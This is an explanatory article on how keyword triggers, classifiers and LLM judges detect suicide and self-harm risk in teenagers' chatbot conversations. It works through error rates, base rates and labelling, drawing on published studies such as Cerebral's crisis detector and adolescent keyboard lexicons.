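# Whether keyword triggers can detect risk in teenagers' conversations with chatbots

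## What the monitors look for and how their errors are counted

Software that monitors teenagers' conversations with chatbots scans the text for signs of suicide, self-harm or sexual exploitation, and alerts an adult when it finds a match. The simplest method is the keyword trigger, which flags any text containing a word or phrase from a fixed list, called the lexicon. Some products add a classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to give each text a risk score, or an LLM judge, a large language model instructed to decide whether a message or conversation shows risk. A parent or school considering such a product will mostly want to know whether it will raise an alert when a teenager tells a chatbot something alarming, and how often it will raise one over nothing.

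Sometimes the chatbot company monitors the conversations itself. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, and parents who link their account to a teenager's can now receive notifications about high-risk conversations, according to *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), a product assessment by the Youth AI Safety Institute, an arm of the children's media nonprofit Common Sense Media. Other parents buy a monitoring app. *Exploring Parents’ Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts* (Burke, Bettis and colleagues, 2025) studied one such app, MMGuardian, which runs continuously on the child's phone and checks social media, web browsing and text messages. Schools use separate software on school accounts and devices. Parents' apps and school software are third-party monitors, meaning that they come from neither the teenager nor the chatbot company.

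All of the monitors count several different things as "risk". Suicidal ideation means thoughts of suicide, which may be passive (wishing to be dead or not to exist) or active (thinking of killing oneself, with or without a plan). Non-suicidal self-injury is hurting oneself on purpose without meaning to die. Grooming is building a child's trust over time to exploit the child sexually. A monitor can do well on one of these and badly on another, so a single error rate for "risk" doesn't show how well it detects each one.

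### How many teenagers talk to chatbots, and about what

Most American teenagers have used a chatbot. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), which surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026, found that 71% of those aged 13 to 15 and 77% of those aged 16 or 17 had done so. A second Common Sense Media survey, described in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), found that 47% of teenagers use AI in their free time at least weekly.

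Figures for the use of AI companions (chatbots that people use, or companies design, for friendship, romance, role-play or emotional support) vary widely. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) found that 16% of teenagers had used chatbots for casual conversation. In *Teens are having disturbing interactions with chatbots*, Chatterjee (2025) reported data from the online safety company Aura showing that 42% of adolescents who use chatbots use them for companionship. An earlier Common Sense Media survey found that 72% of 13- to 17-year-olds had interacted with an AI companion and 13% did so daily, according to CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*. These figures can't all be measuring the same behaviour. Pew asked about conversation, Aura drew partly on device data, and "interacted with" includes teenagers who tried a companion only once.

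The share of teenagers who disclose anything personal is the more useful figure for a monitor. Common Sense Media found that, among those who use AI, 39% of 13- to 15-year-olds and 48% of 16- to 17-year-olds had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. About 13% of all AI users aged 9 to 17 did so at least weekly. *Most Kids Use AI Chatbots, Some Seeking Advice on Sensitive Topics* (Vilcarino, 2026) reported that many young people turn to chatbots for guidance after confusing or harmful experiences online, including sexual ones.

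Teenagers who confide in chatbots also differ from teenagers in general. In the Common Sense Media survey, 45% of AI users who felt lonely at least sometimes had discussed feelings or problems with AI, compared with 31% of those who rarely or never felt lonely. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) describes a survey of 5,500 students aged 9 to 17 by the JED Foundation, a mental health nonprofit. Nearly two-thirds used chatbots both for schoolwork and for companionship or in moments of distress, and those who turned to AI in distress were more likely to report past suicidal thoughts and attempts. Kayla Anderson, who leads research at the foundation, cautioned that the data cannot show whether AI use worsens mental health or troubled students seek it out. The direction of cause hardly matters for counting errors, because either way emotional conversations with chatbots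 probably include a larger share of teenagers at risk than a school's whole enrolment does, though these surveys don't give an exact share.

### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose a monitor scans 10,000 messages, of which 100 truly show risk. The numbers below are invented.

| | Truly risky | Harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flag | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| No flag | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
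| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of risky texts that the monitor flags. In the table, it is 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false negative rate is the share it misses, 20%. Specificity is the share of harmless texts that the monitor does not flag, here 9,405 out of 9,900, or 95%, so the false positive rate is 5%. The base rate is the share of all texts that are risky, here 1%. Precision, also called positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are correct, here 80 out of 575, or about 14%.

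So a monitor with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, which sounds respectable, is wrong six times out of seven when it raises a flag. The reason is that harmless messages outnumber risky ones by 99 to 1, and 5% of a very large pile is still a large pile. The general formula is:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

With the table's figures, this gives a precision of (0.80 × 0.01) / (0.80 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 0.008 / 0.0575, or again about 14%. If the base rate were halved, precision would fall to roughly 7% with no change in the software.

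Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is close to useless here. The monitor in the table is right on 9,485 of 10,000 messages, or about 95%, while a monitor that never flagged anything would be right on 99%.

A classifier's operator also chooses a threshold, the score above which the monitor raises a flag. Suppose a higher threshold cuts the false alarms from 495 to 99 but also cuts the correct flags from 80 to 60. Precision rises to 38%, but the monitor misses 40 risky messages instead of 20. A plain keyword trigger produces no score, so its operator can make a similar trade only by changing the lexicon or the matching rule. Companies weigh these errors differently. Burke and colleagues note that MMGuardian deliberately makes its suicide alerts highly sensitive, so some of them flag slang, ambiguous phrases or text about somebody else. Nobody has independently validated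 those alerts, because the algorithm is proprietary.

High precision is possible when the base rate is high. *Predicting short-term suicidal thoughts in adolescents using machine learning* describes a model that predicted next-day suicidal thoughts in adolescents who had recently been in hospital. It had a sensitivity of 81%, a specificity of 82% and a precision of 74%, which imply a base rate of about 39%. With the same sensitivity and specificity at a base rate of 1%, precision would be about 4%.

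Precision figures from tests of monitors can mislead, because testers need plenty of risky examples and so tend to build collections in which risk is common. Of the 390 distinct mental-health prompts in the Youth AI Safety Institute's ChatGPT tests, 201 warranted a crisis resource, a base rate of 52%. Such a collection is a sensible way to find out what a product misses, but a precision figure from it would be almost useless for predicting the alerts that a parent of an ordinary teenager would receive.

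### Who decides that a message is truly risky

Every number in the table depends on someone first sorting the messages into "truly risky" and "harmless." There are several ways to sort them, and they give different results.

Clinicians can judge the text. For the ChatGPT tests, three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance which prompts called for a crisis resource. The institute did not calculate how often its raters agreed, so it is unclear how many prompts were hard to classify. A clinician who sees only one message also cannot know whether its writer is in danger, joking or quoting a song.

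Asking teenagers directly about suicidal thoughts gets nearer to the state of mind the monitor is supposed to detect, provided they answer honestly. Many tell some people and not others. Burke and colleagues cite research in which roughly 35% to 43% of young people with a history of self-injurious thoughts or behaviour said they had never told their parents, and parents generally report less of it than their children do. A parent who reads an alert and concludes it was a false alarm may therefore be wrong.

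Researchers can instead track who later attempts or dies by suicide. These outcomes are less open to interpretation, but they are rare and may come years after the message, for reasons that have little to do with what the teenager typed.

Clinicians try to make their questions uniform with instruments such as the *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale*. The first question in its primary-care version is about passive ideation, and covers whether the person has wished in the past month to be dead or to fall asleep and not wake up. The next is about active ideation: "Have you had any actual thoughts of killing yourself?" The full scale grades the severity of ideation in five steps. *Resilience and its association with hopelessness, depression, loneliness, post-traumatic stress disorder*, a study from Nairobi that used the scale, lists them as a wish to be dead, non-specific active thoughts,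 thoughts with a method, intent, and intent with a plan. The scale records behaviour separately, including non-suicidal self-injury.

A monitor's measured sensitivity depends on how severe suicidal thinking must be before a labeller counts it as a case. If a teenager types that it would be nice not to wake up tomorrow and the monitor doesn't flag it, that is a miss if the labeller counts passive ideation but correct if only active thoughts count. *Emergency department presentations with suicide and self-harm ideation* notes that suicidal ideation has no universally accepted definition and can mean anything from a general tiredness of life to active planning. Two vendors could therefore use different definitions and publish different sensitivities for monitors that behave identically.

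### What stated suicidal thoughts predict

On the best evidence available, even a monitor that detected every statement of suicidal thoughts without mistakes would be poor at identifying the people who go on to die by suicide.

*Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) pooled 71 studies covering about 4.7 million people, 5,811 of whom died by suicide. It treated the expression of suicidal thoughts as if it were a medical test for later suicide. Sensitivity was 41% and specificity 86%, so about six in ten of those who died had not expressed suicidal thoughts when assessed. In primary care, the military and other non-psychiatric settings, sensitivity was 22% and specificity 96%.

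The researchers calculated precision from the 29 studies that followed a group of people forward in time. They couldn't use the other 42, which compared people who had died with chosen controls, because precision is meaningless when a study's own researchers set the proportion of deaths. Over an average of about nine years, precision was 1.7% overall, 3.9% among psychiatric patients and 0.3% among other people. The last figure means that of every thousand people outside psychiatric care who had expressed suicidal thoughts, about three later died by suicide.

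Expressing a suicide plan was associated with about 8.5 times higher odds of later suicide, compared with 3 times higher for a passive wish to die. This difference is suggestive at best, because only four studies measured plans and only two measured a wish to die. Sensitivity also varied widely between studies, from 0% to 97%.

*Clinical characteristics and suicidal ideation as predictors of suicide* (Hayward, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result. The study followed 3,045 presentations to an adult psychiatry service in Scotland and recorded details for 1,000 of them. Of these patients, 474 had suicidal thoughts. Only two of the 3,045 presentations ended in suicide during that episode of care, and the researchers estimated the precision of suicidal thoughts as a predictor at 0.16%. Two deaths are far too few to make that estimate reliable, but they show how rare suicide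 is even among people whom doctors have already referred.

A graded questionnaire can also miss people at risk. *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale Screen Version* reports that in a psychiatric emergency department, the best cut-off on the ideation scale (3 points or more) identified 41.4% of the patients who died by suicide within a year, with a specificity of 75.6%.

These results may not carry over to chatbots, because suicidal thoughts come and go within short periods, and most of the studies that McHugh and colleagues pooled asked about them once and then waited, often for years. They acknowledge that measurements closer to the event might predict better, and a monitor that scans messages every day would measure much closer to it than an annual questionnaire. But closeness in time did not help in one study that Hayward and colleagues cite, in which almost 80% of psychiatric inpatients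 who died by suicide had denied suicidal thoughts in their last verbal communication. Those patients were answering hospital staff, who could have restricted their freedom, and a teenager alone with a chatbot may well be franker. This research doesn't show how much franker, and most of it concerns psychiatric patients rather than teenagers in general.

It is more reasonable for a monitor to detect disclosures that an adult ought to follow up than to predict death. McHugh and colleagues argue that clinicians should ask about suicidal thoughts because the answers convey a person's distress, regardless of what they predict. By that standard, an alert about a teenager who wants to die is correct even if the teenager survives, as is overwhelmingly likely. The labels should therefore come from clinicians' reading and teenagers' own answers. An alert, or the lack of one, is weak evidence of whether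 a particular teenager will die.

### Messages, conversations and users

A monitor's error rate also depends on whether the tester counts by message, by conversation or by month. Suppose a monitor has a false positive rate of 0.1% per message, and a teenager who is not at risk sends 1,000 messages a month in conversations of 20 messages each. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 2% per conversation (1 − 0.999^20) and about 63% per month (1 − 0.999^1,000).

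Sensitivity rises in the same way. A monitor that catches 30% of alarming messages has an 83% chance of catching at least one out of five. That calculation assumes independent errors, so it overstates the sensitivity of a keyword trigger. If the keyword list lacks a teenager's usual phrase for wanting to die, the trigger will miss it all five times.

In the ChatGPT tests, counting by message and counting by user gave very different results. Before OpenAI launched its teen mode in August 2026, testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute used a single account registered to a 13-year-old to send 541 prompts that psychiatrists had judged to be crisis-level. The linked parent received two notifications. That is less than 0.4% of the prompts, although a company might reasonably choose not to notify a parent about every one. The system did catch the only teenager in the test, so it missed no one when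 counted by user. Neither count includes the delay, and the notifications came three hours and three days after the first crisis-level message.

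## How a keyword trigger works and what it catches

A keyword trigger's error rates depend on which phrases are in its lexicon and how strictly it matches them, because it does not represent what a message means.

This example uses an invented lexicon with four entries: "kill myself", "want to die", "suicidal", and the pair "pill" and "overdose" when they occur within five words of each other. The table shows how the procedure handles three invented messages from a teenager to a chatbot.

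| Message | After normalising | Match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I keep thinking about KILLING myself." | i keep think about kill myself | "kill myself" | True hit |
| "this song makes me want to die laughing" | this song make me want to die laugh | "want to die" | Harmless hit |
| "I gave my sister my cat so someone looks after her when I'm gone" | i give my sister my cat so someone look after her when i be go | None | Miss |

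### From message to flag

The software first normalises the text. It puts everything into lower case, strips the punctuation and often reduces each word to its dictionary form, a step called lemmatisation. "Killing", "killed" and "kills" all become "kill", which is why the entry "kill myself" matches the first message. Lemmatisation also removes the tense, so "I wanted to die last year" matches the same entry as "I want to die".

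Single words are the crudest entries in a keyword list. ManagedMethods' *AI vs. Keyword Scanning Self-Harm Monitoring Technology and Suicide Prevention*, a guide from a company that sells monitoring software to schools, says that "cut" would raise an alert for "Let's cut through the red tape" and recommends phrases such as "cut myself" instead. It also advises schools to look for software that lets them set how many times a keyword must appear, which words must appear near it, and how near. Many products also accept regular expressions, which are patterns that can each match many different strings.

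Small choices in writing a keyword list make a big difference to what it catches. When Bloom, Treves and colleagues (2026) built a lexicon for teenagers in *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*, they had to stop "OD", for overdose, from matching inside "good". They replaced "hang", which kept catching "hang out", with "hang mys*", where the asterisk stands for any ending. They counted "pill" only when a word such as "die" or "dead" also appeared.

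Some triggers then check for negation and for who the message is about, but many do neither. Crisis Text Line, an American charity that counsels people by text message, says in *Embracing AI to Save Lives* that it began in 2013 with a list of 50 words, chosen mostly by instinct. The list flagged "I'm not suicidal, just depressed" because of the word "suicidal". A programmer can easily cancel any match that has "not" or "never" within the five words before it, so ManagedMethods overstates the problem when it tells schools that keyword matching cannot handle negation at all. But that rule prevents some false alarms at the risk of a worse error, missing real ones, because it would also cancel the match in "I do not care any more, I want to die".

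Rules about grammatical person have the same problem. If the trigger required "I" or "me" just before "want to die", it would not flag "my friend wants to die". That message isn't a disclosure about the writer, but an adult might still want to know about it. The trigger would still flag the song message in the table, which is in the first person and contains no negation. Only the word "laughing" makes that message harmless.

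The simplest trigger flags a message after one match. A more complex one gives each phrase a weight, adds up the weights and flags the message if the total passes a threshold. Suppose "kill myself" is worth 5 points and "want to die" is worth 4. With a threshold of 5, the trigger doesn't flag the message about the song, but it also doesn't flag a teenager who writes only "I want to die".

A developer can estimate the weights from labelled examples instead of guessing them. *Text Psychometrics* describes a recent lexicon built this way. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, drafted words and phrases for 49 risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviour, and clinicians checked them. The software counts the matches for each risk factor, divides by the length of the text, and passes the results to a statistical model that learns a weight for each factor. The trigger is then a simple classifier, although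 people can still read every term in it.

Crisis Text Line made a similar change. It replaced its list of 50 words with a version that scored phrases by pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a phrase appears in high-risk conversations with how often it would appear there by chance. The new version produced 52% fewer false alarms and a 13% lower miss rate on more than 45,000 new conversations. It also caught people who wrote that they wanted to "take my life" or felt like driving off a bridge, which the old list had missed.

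The last step is the flag, and its effect depends on the system. At Crisis Text Line, a match in someone's opening messages moved them to the top of a queue that a counsellor was about to read anyway, so a false alarm only made someone else wait a little longer. In an app that alerts parents, a false alarm can lead to a conversation at home about suicide.

### The Cerebral study

The most detailed public measurement of a keyword list in daily use comes from Cerebral, an American company that provides mental health care online. It is a few years old and concerns adults, so it is more useful as a benchmark than as a forecast for teenagers. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention of mental health* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes a system called Crisis Message Detector 1, which screened patients' messages to their care teams. Its first stage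 was a list of 275 words and phrases, including some fairly mild ones such as "feel terrible" and "negative thoughts".

A message counted as a crisis if it suggested suicidal thoughts, thoughts of killing someone else, domestic violence or non-suicidal self-injury. The researchers tended to include doubtful cases, so "I'm so depressed" counted. These results for October 2022 are from their table.

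| | Crisis | Not a crisis | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Matched the list | 529 | 9,266 | 9,795 |
| Did not match | 28 | 92,648 | 92,676 |
| Total | 557 | 101,914 | 102,471 |

About 17 harmless messages matched the trigger for every real crisis, even with a specificity of 91%, because only about half a percent of the messages were crises.

The number of misses is less certain than the table suggests. Swaminathan and colleagues report in their text that the list had a sensitivity of 99.3%, a specificity of 91.0% and a precision of 5.7%. When they reviewed the system's failures, they found only 4 crises that the list had missed, but the table has 28. With 28 misses, sensitivity is 529 out of 557, or about 95%. The reported precision doesn't quite match the table either, since 529 out of 9,795 is 5.4%. The unrounded figure, 5.67%, would require about 555 crises among the matches. Perhaps the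 researchers counted some two dozen crises as matches in one place and as misses in the other. They don't explain the difference, so it is safest to quote both sensitivities.

Both figures may be too high, because nobody labelled the 92,676 messages that didn't match. Company policy required staff to pass every crisis message to a specialist team, which recorded the ones the system had missed. The researchers presumed that all the other unmatched messages were harmless, so a crisis that no employee recognised would count as a message the system had correctly left unflagged.

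Even so, catching 95% or more of the known crises is impressive for a list of phrases. It probably helped that the list was very broad and that the writers were patients contacting a mental health service, who had good reason to say plainly what was wrong. A teenager who confides in a chatbot might be just as plain, but we can't tell from Cerebral's data.

### What the second stage added

Cerebral could not have asked its crisis specialists to read nearly 10,000 matches a month to find some 500 crises. Each match therefore went on to a logistic regression, a statistical model that turns a weighted sum into a probability:

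probability of crisis = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Each x measures how prominent a particular phrase of one to five words is in the message, and is higher for phrases that are rare in other messages. Each b is a weight learned from labelled examples, and the final version had only 1,202 of them. To choose a threshold, the researchers asked six clinicians, managers and data scientists how many false alarms they would review to avoid one miss, and the group settled on 20.

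The second stage raised precision, the share of alerts that were correct, from under 6% to 66%. Sensitivity was still about 97% by the researchers' count. They reviewed 17 missed crises and found that 13 had matched the list but were filtered out at the second stage.

The paper also gives the system a specificity of 97%, but this figure must apply only to harmless messages that had already matched the list. There were roughly 9,300 of these in October, and if 3% of them raised an alert, that gives about 280 false alarms, which fits the precision of 66%. If 3% of all harmless messages that month had raised an alert, there would have been about 3,000 false alarms, and precision would have been around 15%. With 280 false alarms, specificity across all messages must have been about 99.7%, which agrees with the paper's daily figures of 99.4% to 99.9%. Anyone comparing the 97% with another product's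 specificity over all messages would overstate Cerebral's false alarms about tenfold.

On an earlier test, the same kind of model had a specificity of 12%. That test used 481 messages, a third of them crises. A random sample of 596 matching messages had contained only 17 crises, so the researchers added messages that patients had sent in the week before a recorded crisis. As a result, many of the harmless messages came from people who were about to have a crisis. One such message read, in part, "I used to want things, now I don't want anything". These messages were much harder for the model to distinguish from crises than a thank-you note or a question about an appointment.

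Swaminathan and colleagues support this explanation with the model's scores. The median harmless message scored 0.079 in the earlier test and 0.019 in October. But both medians are above the stated threshold of 0.01. At that threshold, the model would have flagged more than half of the harmless matches in October, not 3%, so the reported scores or threshold must be wrong. The 66% precision is more reliable because specialists marked each alert as right or wrong when it reached them.

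The 12% deserves more attention because it's the better guide to one hard task, telling whether an already depressed child's message today is worse than yesterday's. Parents of depressed children want to know this, and a monitor tested mostly on appointment requests has not shown that it can tell them.

Cerebral's youngest patients were 18 to 21. They sent 5,579 messages in October, of which 525 matched the list and about 40 were crises. Sensitivity was 97.6%, specificity 96.5% and precision 70%, all close to the results for all patients. With so few crises, the precision could plausibly be from 57% to 82%. The result is mildly reassuring about young adults in treatment, but it is little evidence about a 14-year-old who isn't in treatment.

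### Lists tested on teenagers

Bloom and colleagues provide the best measurement on adolescents. Their participants installed an app that recorded what they typed on their phones, including messages, searches and notes. The researchers built their lexicon partly from Cerebral's list and another older list, and added teenagers' own vocabulary. Trained staff read all 171,468 entries from 22 high-risk participants aged 13 to 18 and judged 749 of them, or 0.44%, to be related to suicide. The lexicon caught 86% of these, and 57% of the entries it flagged were related to suicide. The older lists did worse, even though the researchers used only their explicitly suicidal terms.

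This lexicon missed more than Cerebral's list but was about ten times as precise, at a similar base rate. Part of the difference is that its phrases were narrower, but the two studies also labelled different things. Cerebral's staff were looking for crises, while Bloom and colleagues counted any reference to suicide, including jokes and remarks about celebrities, and such references are much easier for a list to detect than a person who is suicidal.

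To measure that gap, the researchers ran the lexicon over all 2.14 million entries from one group of 208 teenagers and had staff read all 8,247 entries that it flagged. About 53% of the flagged entries concerned suicide. Of those, an estimated 20% were jokes or exaggeration, and only 14.5% expressed the writer's own current and active suicidal thoughts or behaviour in earnest. Multiplying 53% by 14.5% suggests that about 8% of flags were genuine in that strict sense, which is not far above the precision of Cerebral's list. The figure would be higher if passive ideation also counted, as many parents would want.

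Teenagers with a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour joked about suicide about as often as those without. But the odds that an entry contained an earnest statement about the writer's own current suicidal thoughts were about three times higher if the writer had such a history. A trigger that matches "kill myself" flags jokes and earnest statements in the same way.

The list also performed worse where risk was lower. In a group of 30 children aged 8 to 16, only 34 of 54,221 entries (0.06%) concerned suicide. The F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity into one number between 0 and 1, fell from 0.68 to 0.40. Thirty-four entries are too few to measure the list's performance precisely, but a drop would be expected at such a low base rate.

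Private Instagram messages show a similar mixture. *Triaging Casual From Critical* (Qadir, Alsoubai and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,019 excerpts in which people aged 13 to 21 used the language of suicide or self-harm. Its table classes 1,262 as hyperbole, 498 as disclosures about the writer and 259 as being about somebody else. The paper's text gives the largest number for disclosures instead, but the table is probably right, because *I'm gonna KMS* (Ali, Qadir and colleagues, 2024), which first annotated these conversations, found that most of them were hyperbole or humour. On the table's figures, only about a quarter of the flags would be personal disclosures even if a keyword list flagged all of these excerpts and nothing else.

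Counting matches over days may be more useful than reacting to each one. *In their own words* (Treves, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) applied the same youth lexicon to the language of five teenagers who were hospitalized during a suicidal crisis. For four, suicide-related language rose above their own average in the ten days before admission, and for one it reached 11 times the average on the day before. It also rose at times when no hospital stay followed. Five cases are too few to estimate an error rate, and the researchers chose them because a crisis had occurred. But the results suggest comparing a teenager's language with their own past language, which a trigger that treats each message separately cannot do.

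### The words that predicted emergencies

People who write a lexicon tend to begin with "suicide" and "die", but other words can also signal risk. Crisis Text Line could look for them in its data because it knew which conversations had ended with a counsellor calling the emergency services. In an announcement about 129 million messages, Crisis Text Line (2020) reported that such a call was more likely when a conversation included "acetaminophen", "Ibuprofens" or "800mg". A life-threatening outcome was 4.4 times more likely when a conversation included the pill emoji.

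The announcement doesn't specify the comparison behind "more likely", but the Living Library's *This emoji could mean your suicide risk is high, according to AI* gives it as conversations containing the word "suicide". Compared with those, conversations containing the name of a painkiller or "antifreeze" were two to three times more likely to end in a rescue. Nancy Lublin, then the charity's chief executive, had earlier given a much higher figure, telling Wollner (2017), in *To: Anyone. Help Me*, that "ibuprofen", "Advil" or "aspirin" made a 911 call sixteen times more likely than "suicide" did. Neither source gives the counts behind its ratios, so the later, smaller figures are better to use, but only as rough guides.

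The general finding is believable. Many people who contact a crisis line mention suicide, so the word does little to distinguish between them. Someone who names a drug and a dose may be holding the drug or have already taken it. Counsellors call an ambulance in exactly that situation, so these words partly predict whether a conversation meets their rule for calling. The charity later trained neural networks. According to Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis*, these identified thousands of high-risk words and combinations, many of them stronger signs of risk than "suicide" alone.

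Copying these words straight into a monitor for teenagers would be a mistake. Everyone who texts a crisis line has already signalled that something is wrong, but a teenager who asks a chatbot about ibuprofen most likely has a headache or period pain. Bloom and colleagues dealt with this by counting "pill" only alongside a word about death or overdose. They also tried a list of emojis, but it didn't improve the results.

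### The case for lists

Bloom and colleagues give several reasons to use lexicons despite these error rates: they are fast, cheap, interpretable and energy-efficient, and they protect privacy. A phone can search for a few hundred phrases without sending a teenager's conversations to another company's servers. A parent or school choosing between two monitors might reasonably accept more false alarms for that privacy.

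It also helps that people can inspect a keyword list. When a review by Cerebral's researchers found four crises that their list had missed, they could see exactly which phrases to add, including "tired of being alive" and "not exist". Bloom and colleagues have published their lexicon and code, so anyone can check whether a particular phrase would raise a flag. Burke and colleagues could not do that with MMGuardian because its algorithm is secret. Most companies that use lists don't publish them either, so this advantage is often only theoretical.

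A keyword list can even be more accurate than a language model. On the teenagers' phone entries, GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024, caught 86%, the same share as the lexicon, but with a precision of only 36%. The comparison favoured the lexicon, because the researchers had refined it on 12,000 entries from one of the two groups of teenagers, while the model received eight examples and no further training. Newer models that classify text by meaning may do much better.

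The strongest case for a keyword list is as a wide first filter. Cerebral's list filtered out 90% of messages before a more resource-intensive second stage, while keeping at least 95% of the known crises. About one in 18 of the remaining messages was a crisis, compared with one in 184 before filtering. Patients also got help sooner. Before the system was introduced, a message waited more than nine hours on average for a response. Afterwards, a specialist typically assessed a crisis message within about ten minutes.

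A first filter needs to be broad, though, because later stages can't recover the messages it misses. If a keyword list catches 86% of the relevant messages, the whole system catches at most 86%, however good the model that follows. Cerebral had some protection against this because its staff still read the messages that the software didn't flag. Usually nobody does this for a third-party monitor on a teenager's phone, so a disclosure that uses none of the listed keywords goes unnoticed.

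## Classifiers and language models that read for meaning

A keyword trigger will not flag "they'd all manage better without me" unless its lexicon includes those words. Software trained on large amounts of text is more likely to catch the sentence because it can detect a resemblance to other sentences about not wanting to exist. A monitor can send the text to a moderation API (a vendor's ready-made scoring service), run a classifier on embeddings (numerical representations of text), or use an LLM judge to assess the conversation. In practice, the most important factors are how much of the conversation the software reads and who decided what counts as risk.

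### Moderation APIs

A developer sends text to a vendor's moderation service, which returns a score for each of a fixed set of categories, along with a yes-or-no flag. OpenAI's service has 13 categories, three of which cover self-harm in general, intent to self-harm, and instructions for self-harm. It is free and responds in about a fifth of a second, so a small company building a monitor has good reason to try it.

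Vendors designed these services to catch text that breaks their content policies, not to find children in trouble. A child who writes that nobody at home has bought food for a week has not broken any policy, and OpenAI's service has no category for neglect.

In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's service on 1,800 messages that language models had written and clinicians had labelled. Half showed one of nine kinds of crisis, including suicide, psychosis and neglect, and half were routine health messages about things like appointments and bills. The service caught 41.9% of the crises and raised only one false alarm. It caught under 10% of some kinds of crisis and about 92% of others, so the overall figure mostly reflects which kinds the testers included.

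The same test included a filter from Verily, a health technology company, that uses an LLM with clinical instructions. The filter had a sensitivity of 99.0% and a specificity of 99.2%. Eight of the study's nine authors work for Verily and own shares in it. The test was also easy, since 91% of the crisis messages stated the danger outright.

Both products wrongly flagged a larger share of harmless messages in a second set, 794 messages from the suicide and self-harm part of a public NVIDIA dataset. Specificity fell to 85.9% for Verily's filter and 89.9% for OpenAI's service. If 2% of messages were crises, Verily's filter would have a precision of 72% based on the first set's results, but about 12% based on the second's. The precision of OpenAI's service would fall from 90% to about 15%. Both calculations use the same software and assumed base rate, so the drop probably occurred because the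 second set's harmless messages were harder to recognise as harmless than a question about a bill.

### Classifiers built on embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a language model computes from a piece of text. Training gives similar lists to texts that people use in similar ways. "I don't want to wake up" and "I wish I could sleep forever" share few words, but their embeddings should be similar. A classifier turns those numbers into a probability, much as Cerebral's second stage did with phrases.

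This lets the classifier recognise a phrase that nobody listed, but only if its labelled examples included something similar. The classifier is also much harder to fix than a lexicon, because nobody can find the error by reading several hundred numbers.

An older study, *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk* (Broadbent, Medina Grespan and colleagues, 2023), shows both the benefit and the drawback. It used 5,992 conversations from SafeUT, an app in the western United States for texting with crisis counsellors. The counsellors had rated 14.7% of the conversations as more than low risk. The researchers trained one model on embeddings and another on word frequencies, then compared them on conversations not used in training.

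| | Embeddings | Word frequencies |
|---|---:|---:|
| False positive rate | 7.1% | 2.2% |
| False negative rate | 38.0% | 60.5% |
| Precision | 59.5% | 75.6% |

The embedding model missed far fewer risky conversations than the word-frequency model, partly because it flagged more conversations. Given one higher-risk and one lower-risk conversation, the embedding model would score the higher-risk one higher about 90% of the time, and the word-frequency model about 88% of the time. These figures don't depend on the threshold for flagging a conversation. With a lower threshold, the word-frequency model would probably have closed much of the gap in missed conversations.

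Four reviewers then reread the 65 conversations where the embedding model had disagreed with the counsellors' labels. They thought 15 of the 32 apparent misses were lower risk after all, and they found some discussion of suicide in 20 of the 33 apparent false alarms. So the labels were far from perfect. But rereading only the disagreements could make the model look better and not worse, and some of the labels it matched were presumably doubtful too.

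The SafeUT figures would be worse for ordinary conversations, where risk is rarer. At a base rate of 1%, the embedding model's precision would be about 8%. The model's input also included the counsellors' messages, and a worried counsellor asks about suicide directly. A chatbot may never ask, which would leave a monitor with less evidence.

### LLM judges

An LLM judge receives written instructions along with the text, and it can return its reasons as well as a verdict. The developer can change what it looks for by editing the instructions, without new training examples. But small differences in the instructions can change the error rates a great deal.

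Song, Escobar-Viera and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media*, had GPT-5 sort posts from two Reddit forums using three different prompts. They counted every post from r/SuicideWatch as suicidal and every post from r/teenagers as harmless. With a prompt that told it to be extremely sensitive, GPT-5 caught nearly 100% of the suicidal posts but, judging by the scores, also flagged about four in five of the r/teenagers posts. With a sceptical prompt, it caught 90% and flagged roughly 15% of the r/teenagers posts. With a prompt that asked for balanced, expert judgment, it caught 85% and flagged about 14%. A developer would have been unlikely to guess, without running the test, that the balanced prompt would miss more suicidal posts than the sceptical one.

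The researchers also tried 1,605 posts that a language model had written to hint at suicide without mentioning it. GPT-5 caught 99% of these with the sensitive prompt, 56% with the sceptical one and 52% with the expert one. This set had no harmless posts, so software that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

A smaller model, BERT, beat GPT-5 on the Reddit posts after training on other posts from the same forums. It caught 97% and, by the same arithmetic, raised false alarms on about 2% of the teenagers' posts. This is weaker evidence for BERT than it seems, because the posts were labeled only by forum, and a model trained on both forums can learn what a typical r/teenagers post looks like without learning much about suicide.

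LLM judges seem to depend very little on particular words. *SuiChat-CN* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well more than 40 language models could sort excerpts from Chinese Telegram groups about suicide into six categories. When the researchers masked every suicide-related word, GPT-5's F1 score fell only from 72 to 70 out of 100, whereas a keyword trigger would have found nothing. When they restored the words but removed all the surrounding messages, the score fell to 69. Other language models had supplied some of the labels, which may have inflated the tested models' scores.

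Different models can also disagree about the same conversation. When Wang and colleagues had 17 models label 11,189 conversations, weighting some models' votes more than others, the models reached two-thirds agreement on only 64% of them. A company that replaces the model behind its monitor may therefore change the monitor's error rates, even if it keeps the same prompt.

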